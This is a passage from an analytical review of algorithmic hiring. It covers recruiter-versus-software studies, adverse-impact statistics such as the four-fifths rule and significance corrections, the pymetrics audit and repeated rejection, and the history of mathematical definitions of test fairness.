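Using just one recruiter per interview is another possible explanation, but probably a minor one. When all four recruiters scored the same 100 applicants, their scores correlated 0.66. If the disagreement is random error, the average of four recruiters has a reliability of:

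(4 × 0.66) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.66) = 0.89

Correlations rise with the square root of reliability, so averaging four recruiters' ratings would improve prediction by a factor of √(0.89 ÷ 0.66), or about 1.16, far short of 2.

It is less clear what the software was predicting. Finding a new job within a year depends not only on how good a person is at the work, but also on how hard they look, how many contacts they have and how other employers hire. Seniority also depends heavily on what the person had achieved before the interview. The results may be partly circular too, because more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used this interview platform, and some applicants may have got their new jobs through the same kind of assessment. The study provides good evidence that the software picked up something that employers reward and the recruiters missed, but it does not settle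 whether that makes people better at their jobs.

Software and recruiters would also have shortlisted different people. Compared with the recruiters, the software gave higher scores to women and to members of racial groups underrepresented in technology, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, and lower scores to men and to White and Asian applicants. On a shortlist based on the software's scores, the share of women would have been over 10 percentage points higher and the share of people from underrepresented groups over 7 points higher. An employer could therefore lose women by requiring a recorded interview and then gain some back by letting software score it. The net effect depends on the sizes of the two changes and on how the employer screened applicants before.

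### Job tests and managers who override them

Older studies of job tests followed workers for longer after hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2017), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied managers who received applicants' test scores but could override them. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, managers who did so hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have selected.

This counts against a common argument for leaving the final decision to people. Managers have the test score and also learn things from meeting the applicant, so their exceptions should improve on the algorithm's choices. If the exceptions make things worse, managers are either misreading the extra information or following preferences that have little to do with how long someone stays. Another possibility, which data on length of stay alone can't rule out, is that some managers knowingly chose people who would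 work better but leave sooner. Researchers also have to account for managers in places where good applicants are scarce, who may make more exceptions and lose staff faster whatever method they use.

Aka and colleagues also cite a machine-learning résumé screener that Cowgill studied in 2020. It selected better applicants than human reviewers did and led to more interviews for people with unconventional backgrounds. These applicants may do badly with recruiters who rely on familiar credentials, so a more accurate filter can sometimes also improve their chances.

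Job tests have raised the opposite worry, because minority applicants score lower on some of them. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2008), Autor and Scarborough examined the hiring of retail staff and, in Aka and colleagues' summary, found no evidence that standardised tests harm minority applicants. That may seem odd if the groups' scores differ, but the effect of a test depends on the filter it replaces. Suppose a test passes 30% of majority applicants and 24% of minority applicants, and that majority applicants had the same 30% chance under the old method:

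| Share of minority applicants who passed under the old method | Effect of introducing the test |
|---|---|
| 30% | A fifth fewer minority applicants pass |
| 24% | No change |
| 18% | A third more minority applicants pass |

The test is the same in every row, and its results show a gap of 6 percentage points. In the last row, dropping the test would harm minority applicants, though someone who saw only that gap might conclude that it would help them.

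### Combining recommendations with a recruiter's own search

Most employers that use screening software also keep recruiters, so how the two work together matters more to them than which is better alone. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the gender balance of human, automated and combined recruiting at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has given them a list of recommended candidates, which they can examine or ignore before doing their own search.

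The data cover 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts over 27 months. For each vacancy, Kaya and Bogers compared the share of qualified women who got through with the share of qualified men. They did this separately for the algorithm's recommendations, for searches by recruiters who had ignored the recommendations, and for recruiters who had looked at them first.

In the Danish study at Jobindex, the algorithm alone produced the least balanced lists. Recruiters working without it did better, particularly when they deliberated more, and the fairest lists came from recruiters who first examined its recommendations and then searched for more people. Avery and colleagues found the opposite in the US, where software was more favourable to women than recruiters were. The two studies tested different tools on different tasks. Recruiters at Jobindex also couldn't see a candidate's name,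 photo or gender, whereas those in the US study heard or watched the applicants. The Danish study therefore compared the algorithm with recruiters who already had some protection against bias.

Recruiters chose whether to look at the recommendations, often according to the industry and how hard they expected the vacancy to be. Because vacancies weren't randomly assigned, the benefit of combining automated and human screening is less certain than the experimental results. If recruiters used the recommendations more for jobs in which balanced lists are easier to produce, the combination would look fairer than it is. Jobindex also doesn't know whether employers hired anyone its recruiters contacted, and Kaya works for the company.

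Combining automated and human screening can fail if recruiters stop paying attention. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Dell'Acqua on recruiters who worked with AI of varying quality. It found signs of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel" when the AI was good. More experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI.

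## Measuring selection rates across groups

Selection rates are simple to calculate, but they can change depending on whom the employer counts, which jobs it combines and how many applicants it passes.

### From applicant counts to an impact ratio

The employer first has to define the applicant pool. Suppose it invites 200 men and 200 women to a recorded interview, 100 men and 75 women complete it, and software passes 40% of each group's completed interviews. The selection rates are equal among people who completed the interview, but 20% of the invited men and 15% of the invited women passed, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. This gap comes from the interview requirement, not the scoring, and an employer that counts only completed interviews will miss it. Such a gap is realistic, since women in the US experiment by Avery and colleagues were less likely than men to complete a recorded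 interview.

The employer then calculates each group's impact ratio separately for each job. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The rule's legal future is uncertain because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain it, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

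A hiring process can meet the four-fifths rule at every stage and still fail it overall. If a group's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three stages, and the same comparison group has the highest selection rate each time, the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

### Allowing for chance

The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass, the impact ratio is 0.6, but a filter that ignored gender would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. That figure comes from Fisher's exact test, which counts all the ways of dividing the eight passes among the 20 applicants.

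*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, an early study, shows that the rule can often flag filters that treat groups alike and clear ones that don't. For example, if a filter passes 30% of applicants from each of two groups in the long run, and 50 people from each group apply, one group's pass rate will fall below 80% of the other's more than 40% of the time. If the long-run rates are instead 40% and 30%, the true ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold, but the filter will still meet the rule more than a third of the time.

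For larger samples, the usual alternative to Fisher's test is the Z test, as DCI Consulting Group (2010) explains. It divides the gap between two selection rates by the typical size of a gap due to chance:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n of A + 1/n of B))

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n is the number of applicants in each group. If the filter treats the groups alike, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors usually call a gap that large statistically significant. The same selection rates can pass or fail this test depending on how many people applied:

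| | Small applicant pool | Large applicant pool |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants who pass | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Group B applicants who pass | 9 of 25 (36%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |
| Impact ratio for group B | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| z | 1.25 | 2.51 |

With very large applicant pools, a significance test detects differences too small to matter. If 100,000 people apply from each group and the selection rates are 50% and 49%, the z-statistic is 4.5, but the impact ratio is 0.98. Auditors therefore often require both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a significant z-statistic before they report adverse impact.

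### Testing many jobs at once

An auditor who tests 1,000 jobs at the 5% level should expect about 50 significant gaps even if every filter treats the groups alike. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the share of false alarms among the jobs the auditor flags. It uses each job's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

The auditor ranks the jobs from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × rank ÷ number of jobs. The auditor then finds the last job on the list whose p-value is within its limit, and flags that job and every job before it. With five jobs:

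| Rank | p-value | Limit | Significant without correction | Significant with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

The correction is better suited to surveying a whole market than to investigating a single job. An applicant for the fourth job might reasonably argue that the number of other jobs in the audit has nothing to do with whether that job's filter is biased. Bommasani and colleagues note that uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

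### The effect of a stricter pass mark

An employer can fail the four-fifths rule by becoming more selective, even if the test and the applicants stay the same. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the majority group's average is 0.23 standard deviations higher (d = 0.23). If half the majority group passes, the pass mark is at that group's average, which is 0.23 standard deviations above the minority group's average. About 41% of the minority group passes, so the impact ratio is 41 ÷ 50, or 0.82. If only a fifth of the majority group passes, the pass mark is 0.84 standard deviations above the majority average and 1.07 above the minority average. About 14% of the minority group passes, and the ratio falls to 0.71, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

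| Share of majority group that passes | Impact ratio if d = 0.23 | Impact ratio if d = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.19 |

Comparing two filters by impact ratio is misleading if one passes half of applicants and the other a tenth. The standardised difference doesn't have this problem, but calculating it requires applicants' scores, and an auditor may have only a list of who passed.

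The disparity can also look larger or smaller if the auditor compares rejection rates instead of selection rates. With d at 0.23 and a lenient pass mark, the filter rejects 20% of the majority group and 27% of the minority group. Minority applicants are then 35% more likely to be rejected, although the impact ratio is 0.91, well above the four-fifths threshold. With the strict mark that passes a fifth of the majority group, minority applicants are only 7% more likely to be rejected, although the filter fails the four-fifths rule.

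### Four million applications screened by one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues conducted the largest study of these measures in real hiring. Their data from pymetrics cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how pymetrics checked each model for adverse impact after training it on the game results of an employer's current staff. The company ran the model on a test group, typically more than 10,000 past players with equal proportions from each racial and gender group. If any group's selection-rate ratio was below 0.8, pymetrics' data scientists looked for a different combination of game measurements, and if they found none that worked, they did not release a model. The models did not use race or gender as inputs.

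When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, the results looked reassuring. The selection rates for Hispanic applicants (56.8%) and Asian applicants (53.3%) fell between those for White applicants (58.3%) and Black applicants (52.5%), so every group's impact ratio was at least 0.90. They then tested each position separately, leaving out those with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant:

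| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction removes most of the apparent adverse impact on Hispanic applicants but leaves most of it for Black and Asian applicants. Differences by gender were much rarer. After correction, 17 positions showed adverse impact on women and one showed adverse impact on men.

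These tests compare each group with the group that had the highest selection rate for that position. A group will sometimes rank first by chance, which makes the other groups' ratios look worse than they are. This probably explains some of the flagged positions, but the same problem affects the tests for White applicants, and only 1.9% of those showed adverse impact before correction.

Pooling can hide adverse impact because a group's high selection rate in one job offsets its low rate in another. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, says the data roughly followed this pattern. A constructed example shows how it works:

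| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for the lower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 pass | 60 of 100 pass | 0.83 |
| Finance job | 50 of 100 pass | 35 of 100 pass | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 pass | 95 of 200 pass | 0.95 |

Someone in group B who wants the finance job gains nothing from the group's success in the warehouse.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any of them. Suppose a filter passes 80% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% for another. If three quarters of group A apply for the first job and three quarters of group B for the second, the pooled rates are 65% and 35%, an impact ratio of 0.54. Testing each job separately avoids both mistakes, but each test then has fewer applicants, which makes real gaps harder to detect.

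The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received disproportionately many applications. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants were for these positions, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320, which is larger because many more Asian people applied.

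The study does not establish why the gaps arose. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games is related to race. One game measures willingness to take risks by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may see risk differently. The gaps may also have arisen because the employees who served as examples were not very diverse, but the researchers had no data on this.

The biggest gap in the data is race, which is missing for about 60% of applicants, in part because some employers may not have let pymetrics ask for it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to undercount both the positions with adverse impact and the people affected. The totals are probably too low, but the missing data could make the impact ratios either too high or too low if applicants who state their race tend to score differently from those who don't. The applicants also came from many countries,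 and more than half have no recorded country, so the study applies a US standard to some hiring that US law may not cover.

### Why earlier checks looked better

Researchers at pymetrics had previously analysed 60 of its models, which had screened about 400,000 candidates. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with White ones, and concluded that building models to reduce adverse impact works. But an average can't show whether any particular job had a problem. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10 across models, so if they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8. The pymetrics figures may therefore conflict less with the later study than the two conclusions suggest.

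The vendor also funded the outside audit that Wilson and colleagues carried out in 2020, through a grant to Northeastern University that it paid in full before receiving the findings. Four of the eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that these four did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

The auditors confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly. They tried to get a biased model past the check by manipulating the data on current employees, and failed. pymetrics passed the audit, but the auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how pymetrics retested models on real applicants after release.

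A model could pass the check that Wilson and colleagues audited and still have adverse impact in use, because the test group consisted of past players from around the world, and applicants for a particular job might differ from them in experience, location or reasons for applying. Wilson and colleagues raised this concern and considered retesting on real applicants a reasonable safeguard.

The impact ratio also depends on the pass mark. pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. The one model whose data the auditors could examine in full met the four-fifths rule up to the 80th percentile, but an employer selecting only the top tenth of applicants would have been outside the tested range. At that pass mark, even the small gap in the pooled results could break the rule. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread, selection rates of 58.3% and 52.5% imply a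 d of about 0.15. A pass mark that let through a tenth of White applicants would then give Black applicants an impact ratio of about 0.77.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, one person may fail the same kind of test repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) studies this problem in a simplified model where each firm ranks applicants with either a shared algorithm or its own less accurate evaluation. If the shared algorithm underrates someone, every firm that uses it ranks that person low. The firms' own evaluations make more mistakes, but not necessarily about the same people.

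Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten pymetrics positions were recommended for none, more than they would expect if the decisions were independent. That 4% is only about 21 people. Among the much larger group of 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The figure would be about 3% if each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in the data. Fortune (2026) suggests that repeated rejection may matter even more to job seekers than the racial gaps.

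Some of this excess arose because twelve of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused applicants' stored results. Also, 42 models served positions at more than one company, although few people applied to two companies that used the same model.

Applicants differ in ability, and someone who lacks a skill that many jobs require will tend to be rejected repeatedly even if every employer assesses applicants separately and accurately. So even if repeated rejection is more common than chance predicts, that doesn't show that the models were wrong. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality or of the models' validity, so they could not tell how many of the people who were never recommended would have done the jobs well.

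Researchers compared the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. However, Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removes one of the main reasons employers would reject the same people. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that repeated rejection is specific to algorithms. A better test would follow the same real applicants through employers that share a vendor and employers that don't.

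Applying more widely would have helped applicants pass at least one screen. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them. All 939 would have passed at least 52 models. Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated people applying at random within a narrower set, which included the models they had faced and others that had screened some of the same applicants. In that simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of failing every time fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 positions if the decisions were independent. Passing a screen would only have put the application in front of a recruiter.

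## Deciding whether a group difference is unfair

If a filter passes 20% of one group and 5% of another, the selection rates alone don't establish whether it is faulty. The filter may measure a trait that differs between the groups but is irrelevant to the job. The measure of job performance may be biased, for instance because supervisors' ratings reflect prejudice. Or one group may be better prepared on average, for instance because its members went to better schools.

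Better data can separate these explanations only up to a point. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, distinguish errors in data from injustices that show up in accurate data. If one group had worse schooling, a sound test will show a gap in scores, and the employer still has to decide whether to act on it. This dispute predates hiring software. In 1964 an Illinois official ruled that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test made no allowance for unequal backgrounds. The state's Supreme Court found that Myart had passed the test and declined to rule on whether it was fair.

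The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, and psychologists spent the next decade trying to define a fair test mathematically. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace that work in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2019) and show that machine-learning researchers later arrived at many of the same definitions.

### Rival definitions of a fair test

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased against a group if its predictions for that group were consistently wrong. A regression line gives the average performance expected at each score. Under Cleary's rule, one line must fit every group:

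average performance at a given score in group A = average performance at that score in group B

If members of group B regularly do better than the common line predicts, the test underpredicts their performance and is biased against them. This rule allows the groups to have very different average scores if their performance differs to match.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can meet this condition and still pass far fewer people from one group than could do the job. Thorndike judged the use of the test, including the pass mark, and wanted each group's selection rate to be in proportion to its share of successful workers:

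share of the group that passes ÷ share of the group that would succeed = the same for every group

Here "succeed" means reaching a level of performance that the employer has chosen. Thorndike's rule compares only totals, so the people who pass need not be the ones who would succeed. Nancy Cole's rule, from 1973, concerns the successful workers themselves:

successful workers who pass ÷ all who would succeed = the same for every group

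Robert Linn described a rule that starts from the people who pass, though without recommending it:

successful workers who pass ÷ all who pass = the same for every group

This last ratio is the filter's precision. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined stricter versions, including one that combines Cole's rule with equal pass rates among people who would fail. Most of these definitions have modern equivalents:

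| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Average performance at each score | Calibration within groups, or sufficiency |
| Thorndike | Share who pass ÷ share who would succeed | None in common use |
| Cole | Pass rate among those who would succeed | Equality of opportunity |
| Linn | Success rate among those who pass | Predictive parity, or equal precision |
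| Cole's rule plus its converse | Pass rates among those who would succeed and among those who would fail | Equalised odds, or equal error rates |
| Equal selection rates | Share who pass | Demographic parity |

Cleary's rule resembles calibration, but it compares average performance, whereas a calibrated score gives the probability of success, so that in each group 70% of the people who score 0.7 succeed. Mitchell and colleagues note that a flexible model with plenty of representative, well-measured data tends to become calibrated without special effort. Employers rarely have such data, because they see the performance only of people they hired.

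### One test judged by each rule

A constructed example shows how much the rules can differ. Sackett and colleagues report an average validity of 0.31 for cognitive ability tests and a standardised difference of 0.79 between White and Black test takers. Suppose scores and performance follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, one regression line fits both groups, and a fifth of the majority group reaches the employer's pass mark.

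That mark is 0.842 standard deviations above the majority's average score and 1.632 above the minority's, so about 5% of the minority passes.

Now define success as the level of performance that a fifth of the majority would reach. Because one line fits both groups, the gap in average performance is the validity times the gap in scores:

performance gap = 0.31 × 0.79 = 0.245

The success level is 1.087 standard deviations (0.842 + 0.245) above the minority's average performance, so about 14% of the minority would reach it.

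| Per 1,000 applicants in each group | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 200 | 51 |
| Would succeed | 200 | 139 |
| Pass and would succeed | 67 | 16 |
| Number who pass ÷ number who would succeed (Thorndike) | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Pass rate among those who would succeed (Cole) | 34% | 12% |
| Success rate among those who pass (Linn) | 34% | 32% |
| Pass rate among those who would fail | 17% | 4% |

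The test satisfies Cleary's rule by construction, since a given score corresponds to the same average performance in both groups. It clearly violates Thorndike's and Cole's rules. A minority applicant who would succeed is about a third as likely to pass as an equally good majority applicant.

The rules disagree because the test is a weak predictor. It doesn't measure most of what determines performance, and in this example the groups don't differ on the rest, so a large gap in scores comes with a small gap in performance. If validity were 1, the performance gap would also be 0.79, about 5% of the minority would succeed at the job, and the test would satisfy every rule in the table except equal selection rates. If validity were 0.23, the lower figure that Sackett and colleagues list from newer research, about 15% of the minority would succeed at the job, but still only 5% would pass the test.

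An employer could satisfy the other rules by giving the minority group its own pass mark. The majority's mark stays at 0.84 throughout this table:

| Rule the employer wants to satisfy | Minority pass mark (standard deviations above the majority's average) | Minority applicants who pass | Success rate among them | Pass rate among those who would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linn's | 1.01 | 4% | 34% | 9% |
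| Same pass mark for everyone | 0.84 | 5% | 32% | 12% |
| Thorndike's | 0.30 | 14% | 27% | 27% |
| Cole's | 0.11 | 18% | 25% | 34% |
| Equal selection rates | 0.05 | 20% | 25% | 36% |

Under Thorndike's rule, a minority applicant who scores 0.5 passes and a majority applicant with the same score doesn't, even though the employer expects both to perform equally well. Thorndike accepted that a rule based on individuals' predicted performance would conflict with one based on groups' shares.

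Linn's rule oddly requires a *higher* pass mark here for the group that already passes less often. Minority applicants who pass are bunched closer to the mark than majority applicants who pass, so a slightly smaller share of them succeed. Comparing the success rates of people hired from each group can therefore mislead about how the employer treats borderline applicants. In 1971 Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass proposed looking only at the chance of success for people exactly at the mark. In this example, that chance is the same for both groups when everyone faces the same mark.

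### Darlington's comparison

Richard Darlington put several definitions into a common form in 1971, using three correlations: between group membership and test scores, between group membership and performance, and between test scores and performance. The last is the test's validity. Darlington's four definitions each set a fair value for the first correlation:

1. group–test correlation = group–performance correlation ÷ validity
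2. group–test correlation = group–performance correlation
3. group–test correlation = group–performance correlation × validity
4. group–test correlation = 0

If all the variables follow a joint bell-curve distribution, definition 1 corresponds to Cleary's rule. Definition 2 expresses Thorndike's rule. Definition 3 requires people who perform equally well to get the same average score regardless of group, which is close to the idea behind Cole's rule. Definition 4 requires equal average scores across groups.

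Darlington plotted the definitions for a group–performance correlation of 0.2. The fair group–test correlation then depends on validity as follows:

| Definition | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.5 | Validity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 (Thorndike) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 (equal scores for equal performance) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 (equal average scores) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

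A less valid test may differ more between groups and still count as fair under definition 1, but it must differ less to count as fair under definition 3. Someone who thinks employers should bear the consequences of a weak test will find the first result perverse. However, definition 1 is the only one that keeps the employer from systematically misjudging either group. But if validity is below 0.2 in this example, the correlation that definition 1 requires would exceed 1, so no test could be fair.

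Definition 3 treats job performance as if it caused the test score. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt objected that work done years later can't affect an earlier test. That work is only an imperfect measure of the ability the applicant had when taking the test.

Thorndike's definition always falls between the other two, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Darlington preferred that employers state openly how much predicted performance they would give up for a more diverse intake, then choose the test that best serves both aims.

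### Petersen and Novick's critique

Petersen and Novick pointed out that rules about success and selection have mirror images about failure and rejection, and that a rule and its mirror image can give opposite verdicts. Take two groups of 100 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 40 | 20 |
| Pass | 20 | 10 |
| Number who pass ÷ number who would succeed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
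| Would fail | 60 | 80 |
| Rejected | 80 | 90 |
| Number rejected ÷ number who would fail | 1.33 | 1.13 |

The filter satisfies Thorndike's rule, since it passes one person in each group for every two who would succeed. But by the mirror-image rule, group A is worse off because it has more rejections for each person who would fail. When success rates differ, a filter can satisfy both rules only if it passes exactly as many people from each group as would succeed, here 40 and 20, and few employers have enough jobs to do that.

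Petersen and Novick concluded that group parity rules were unworkable and that using them could mean endorsing the discrimination they were meant to correct. They recommended that employers assign a value to each outcome, such as hiring a good worker or reducing disadvantage, and choose the policy with the highest expected value. This makes the value judgements explicit, but people who disagree about fairness will still assign different values.

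Part of their argument was mistaken. They rejected equal error rates, Hutchinson and Mitchell note, because they believed that these require equal success rates. But a filter can pass 60% of good workers and 20% of poor ones in each group, even if the groups have different proportions of good workers. Those differences become a problem when someone also wants equal precision.

Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness largely stopped after 1976. In 2001, Cole wrote that this research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

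### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

A dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, raised the question again in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants whom police did not rearrest, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk at twice the rate of others. The developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for each race. Mitchell and colleagues explain that both claims were correct. They add that Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved such conflicts unavoidable in ordinary conditions.

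The proof for pass-or-fail decisions takes a few lines. For any group, let:

- p be the share of applicants who would succeed
- t be the pass rate among those who would succeed
- f be the pass rate among those who would fail
- v be the precision, the success rate among those who pass

Good workers who pass make up p × t of the group, and poor ones who pass make up (1 − p) × f. Therefore:

v = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

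Solving for f gives:

f = t × (1 − v) ÷ v × p ÷ (1 − p)

If two groups have the same t and the same v, f depends only on p ÷ (1 − p), which is higher in the group with the larger share of good workers. So if the success rates differ, f must differ too, unless the filter passes no good workers or no poor ones. If it passes no poor workers, v is 1 and f is 0.

For example, a filter could have the same precision and the same pass rate for good workers in two groups of 100:

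| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who pass | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Precision | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Poor workers who pass | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

Poor workers in group A are four times as likely to pass the filter as poor workers in group B. In hiring, many people would accept this difference, because a poor worker who is correctly rejected has a weaker complaint than a good worker who is wrongly rejected. But the employer can't get this result just by choosing pass marks, because the filter also has to be better at telling good workers from poor ones in group B than in group A.

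A similar proof covers scores. Suppose a score estimates the probability of success and is calibrated, so that a group's average score equals its success rate, p. Let a be the average score of people who would succeed and b the average score of people who would fail. Then:

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This rearranges to p ÷ (1 − p) = b ÷ (1 − a). If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, in which everyone who would succeed scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

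Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when groups have different success rates. A group's selection rate is p × t + (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of its applicants who would do the job well, t is the share of those applicants the filter passes, and f is the share of the others it passes. If two groups have the same t and f but different p, their selection rates match only when t equals f. The filter is then useless because it is as likely to pass a poor worker as a good one.

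These proofs don't show how large the conflict is. If the groups' success rates are nearly equal, a filter can come close to satisfying several rules at once. The gap in success rates also depends on how the employer measures success, so a biased measure can create a conflict even when the groups do equally good work.

### Whether employment tests predict equally well for each group

Unlike the choice between definitions, whether a test satisfies Cleary's rule is a factual question. Researchers fit this equation to employees' records:

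performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

With the majority coded 0 and the minority 1, b₂ is the minority's intercept minus the majority's, where an intercept is the height of a group's line at a score of zero. If b₂ is negative and b₃ is zero, the minority's line is lower at every score, and a common line for both groups overpredicts minority performance. If b₃ is not zero, the slopes differ, and the size of the common line's error, and sometimes its direction, depends on the score. A difference in either intercept or slope is called differential prediction.

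For decades, most studies found that slopes rarely differ between groups and that, where intercepts differ, tests usually *over*predict the performance of minority groups. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) describes this consensus and sets out to challenge it. Researchers had reported overprediction for Black and Hispanic Americans, and similar patterns for immigrant groups in the Netherlands and Israel and for Black South Africans. On this evidence, employers who use one regression line for everyone expect slightly too much of minority applicants, so the tests are not biased against them in Cleary's sense.

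A simple formula shows what produces overprediction. If an employer uses the majority's line for everyone and the slopes are equal, then:

overprediction = actual performance gap − validity × score gap

With a validity of 0.31 and a score gap of 0.79 standard deviations, the regression line predicts a performance gap of 0.245. The test therefore overpredicts minority performance by about 0.1 standard deviations if the actual gap is 0.35, and underpredicts it by about 0.1 if the actual gap is 0.15. A modest change in the validity, the score gap or the actual performance gap can reverse the conclusion about which group the test favors.

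Research on Hispanic applicants shows how easily this happens. In 2020, Berry and colleagues combined estimates of the three quantities from separate meta-analyses and found that tests underpredicted Hispanic workers' performance by 0.21 standard deviations. In *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and Berry used 119 studies that each provided all three, and found that tests overpredicted performance by 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the corrections applied. It is better to take all three figures from the same workers, because a performance gap measured in one kind of job may not apply to workers whose score gap was measured in another. However, all 119 studies used the General Aptitude Test Battery, so the result may not extend to other tests.

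### Objections to the evidence

Most studies were too small to find differences in slope. Aguinis and colleagues cite reviews in which the median study of a hiring method had between 68 and 113 people, often with few from minority groups. They calculate that even a large study by Rotundo and Sackett, with 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers, had only about a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference. An 80% chance would have required about 90,000 White and 32,000 Black workers, as well as much more reliable ratings.

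That calculation is less damaging than it looks because it assumes that the true difference was about as small as the one in the data, where validity was 0.15 for White workers and 0.10 for Black workers. A study of that size would have had a better chance of detecting a larger difference. In a second comparison, with 6,296 Black workers, the chance of detection was only 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, but the two validities differed by just 0.01, so missing the difference would matter little to an employer.

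The usual test for intercepts has the opposite problem, because random error in test scores can make it find overprediction. Aguinis and Culpepper (2024), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, set out the mathematics. Suppose performance depends on true ability in exactly the same way in both groups. Random error flattens the line between *observed* scores and performance, so the line predicts too small a performance gap between groups whose average ability differs. If omitted influences play no part, the resulting overprediction is:

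true slope × (1 − reliability of the test) × gap in average ability

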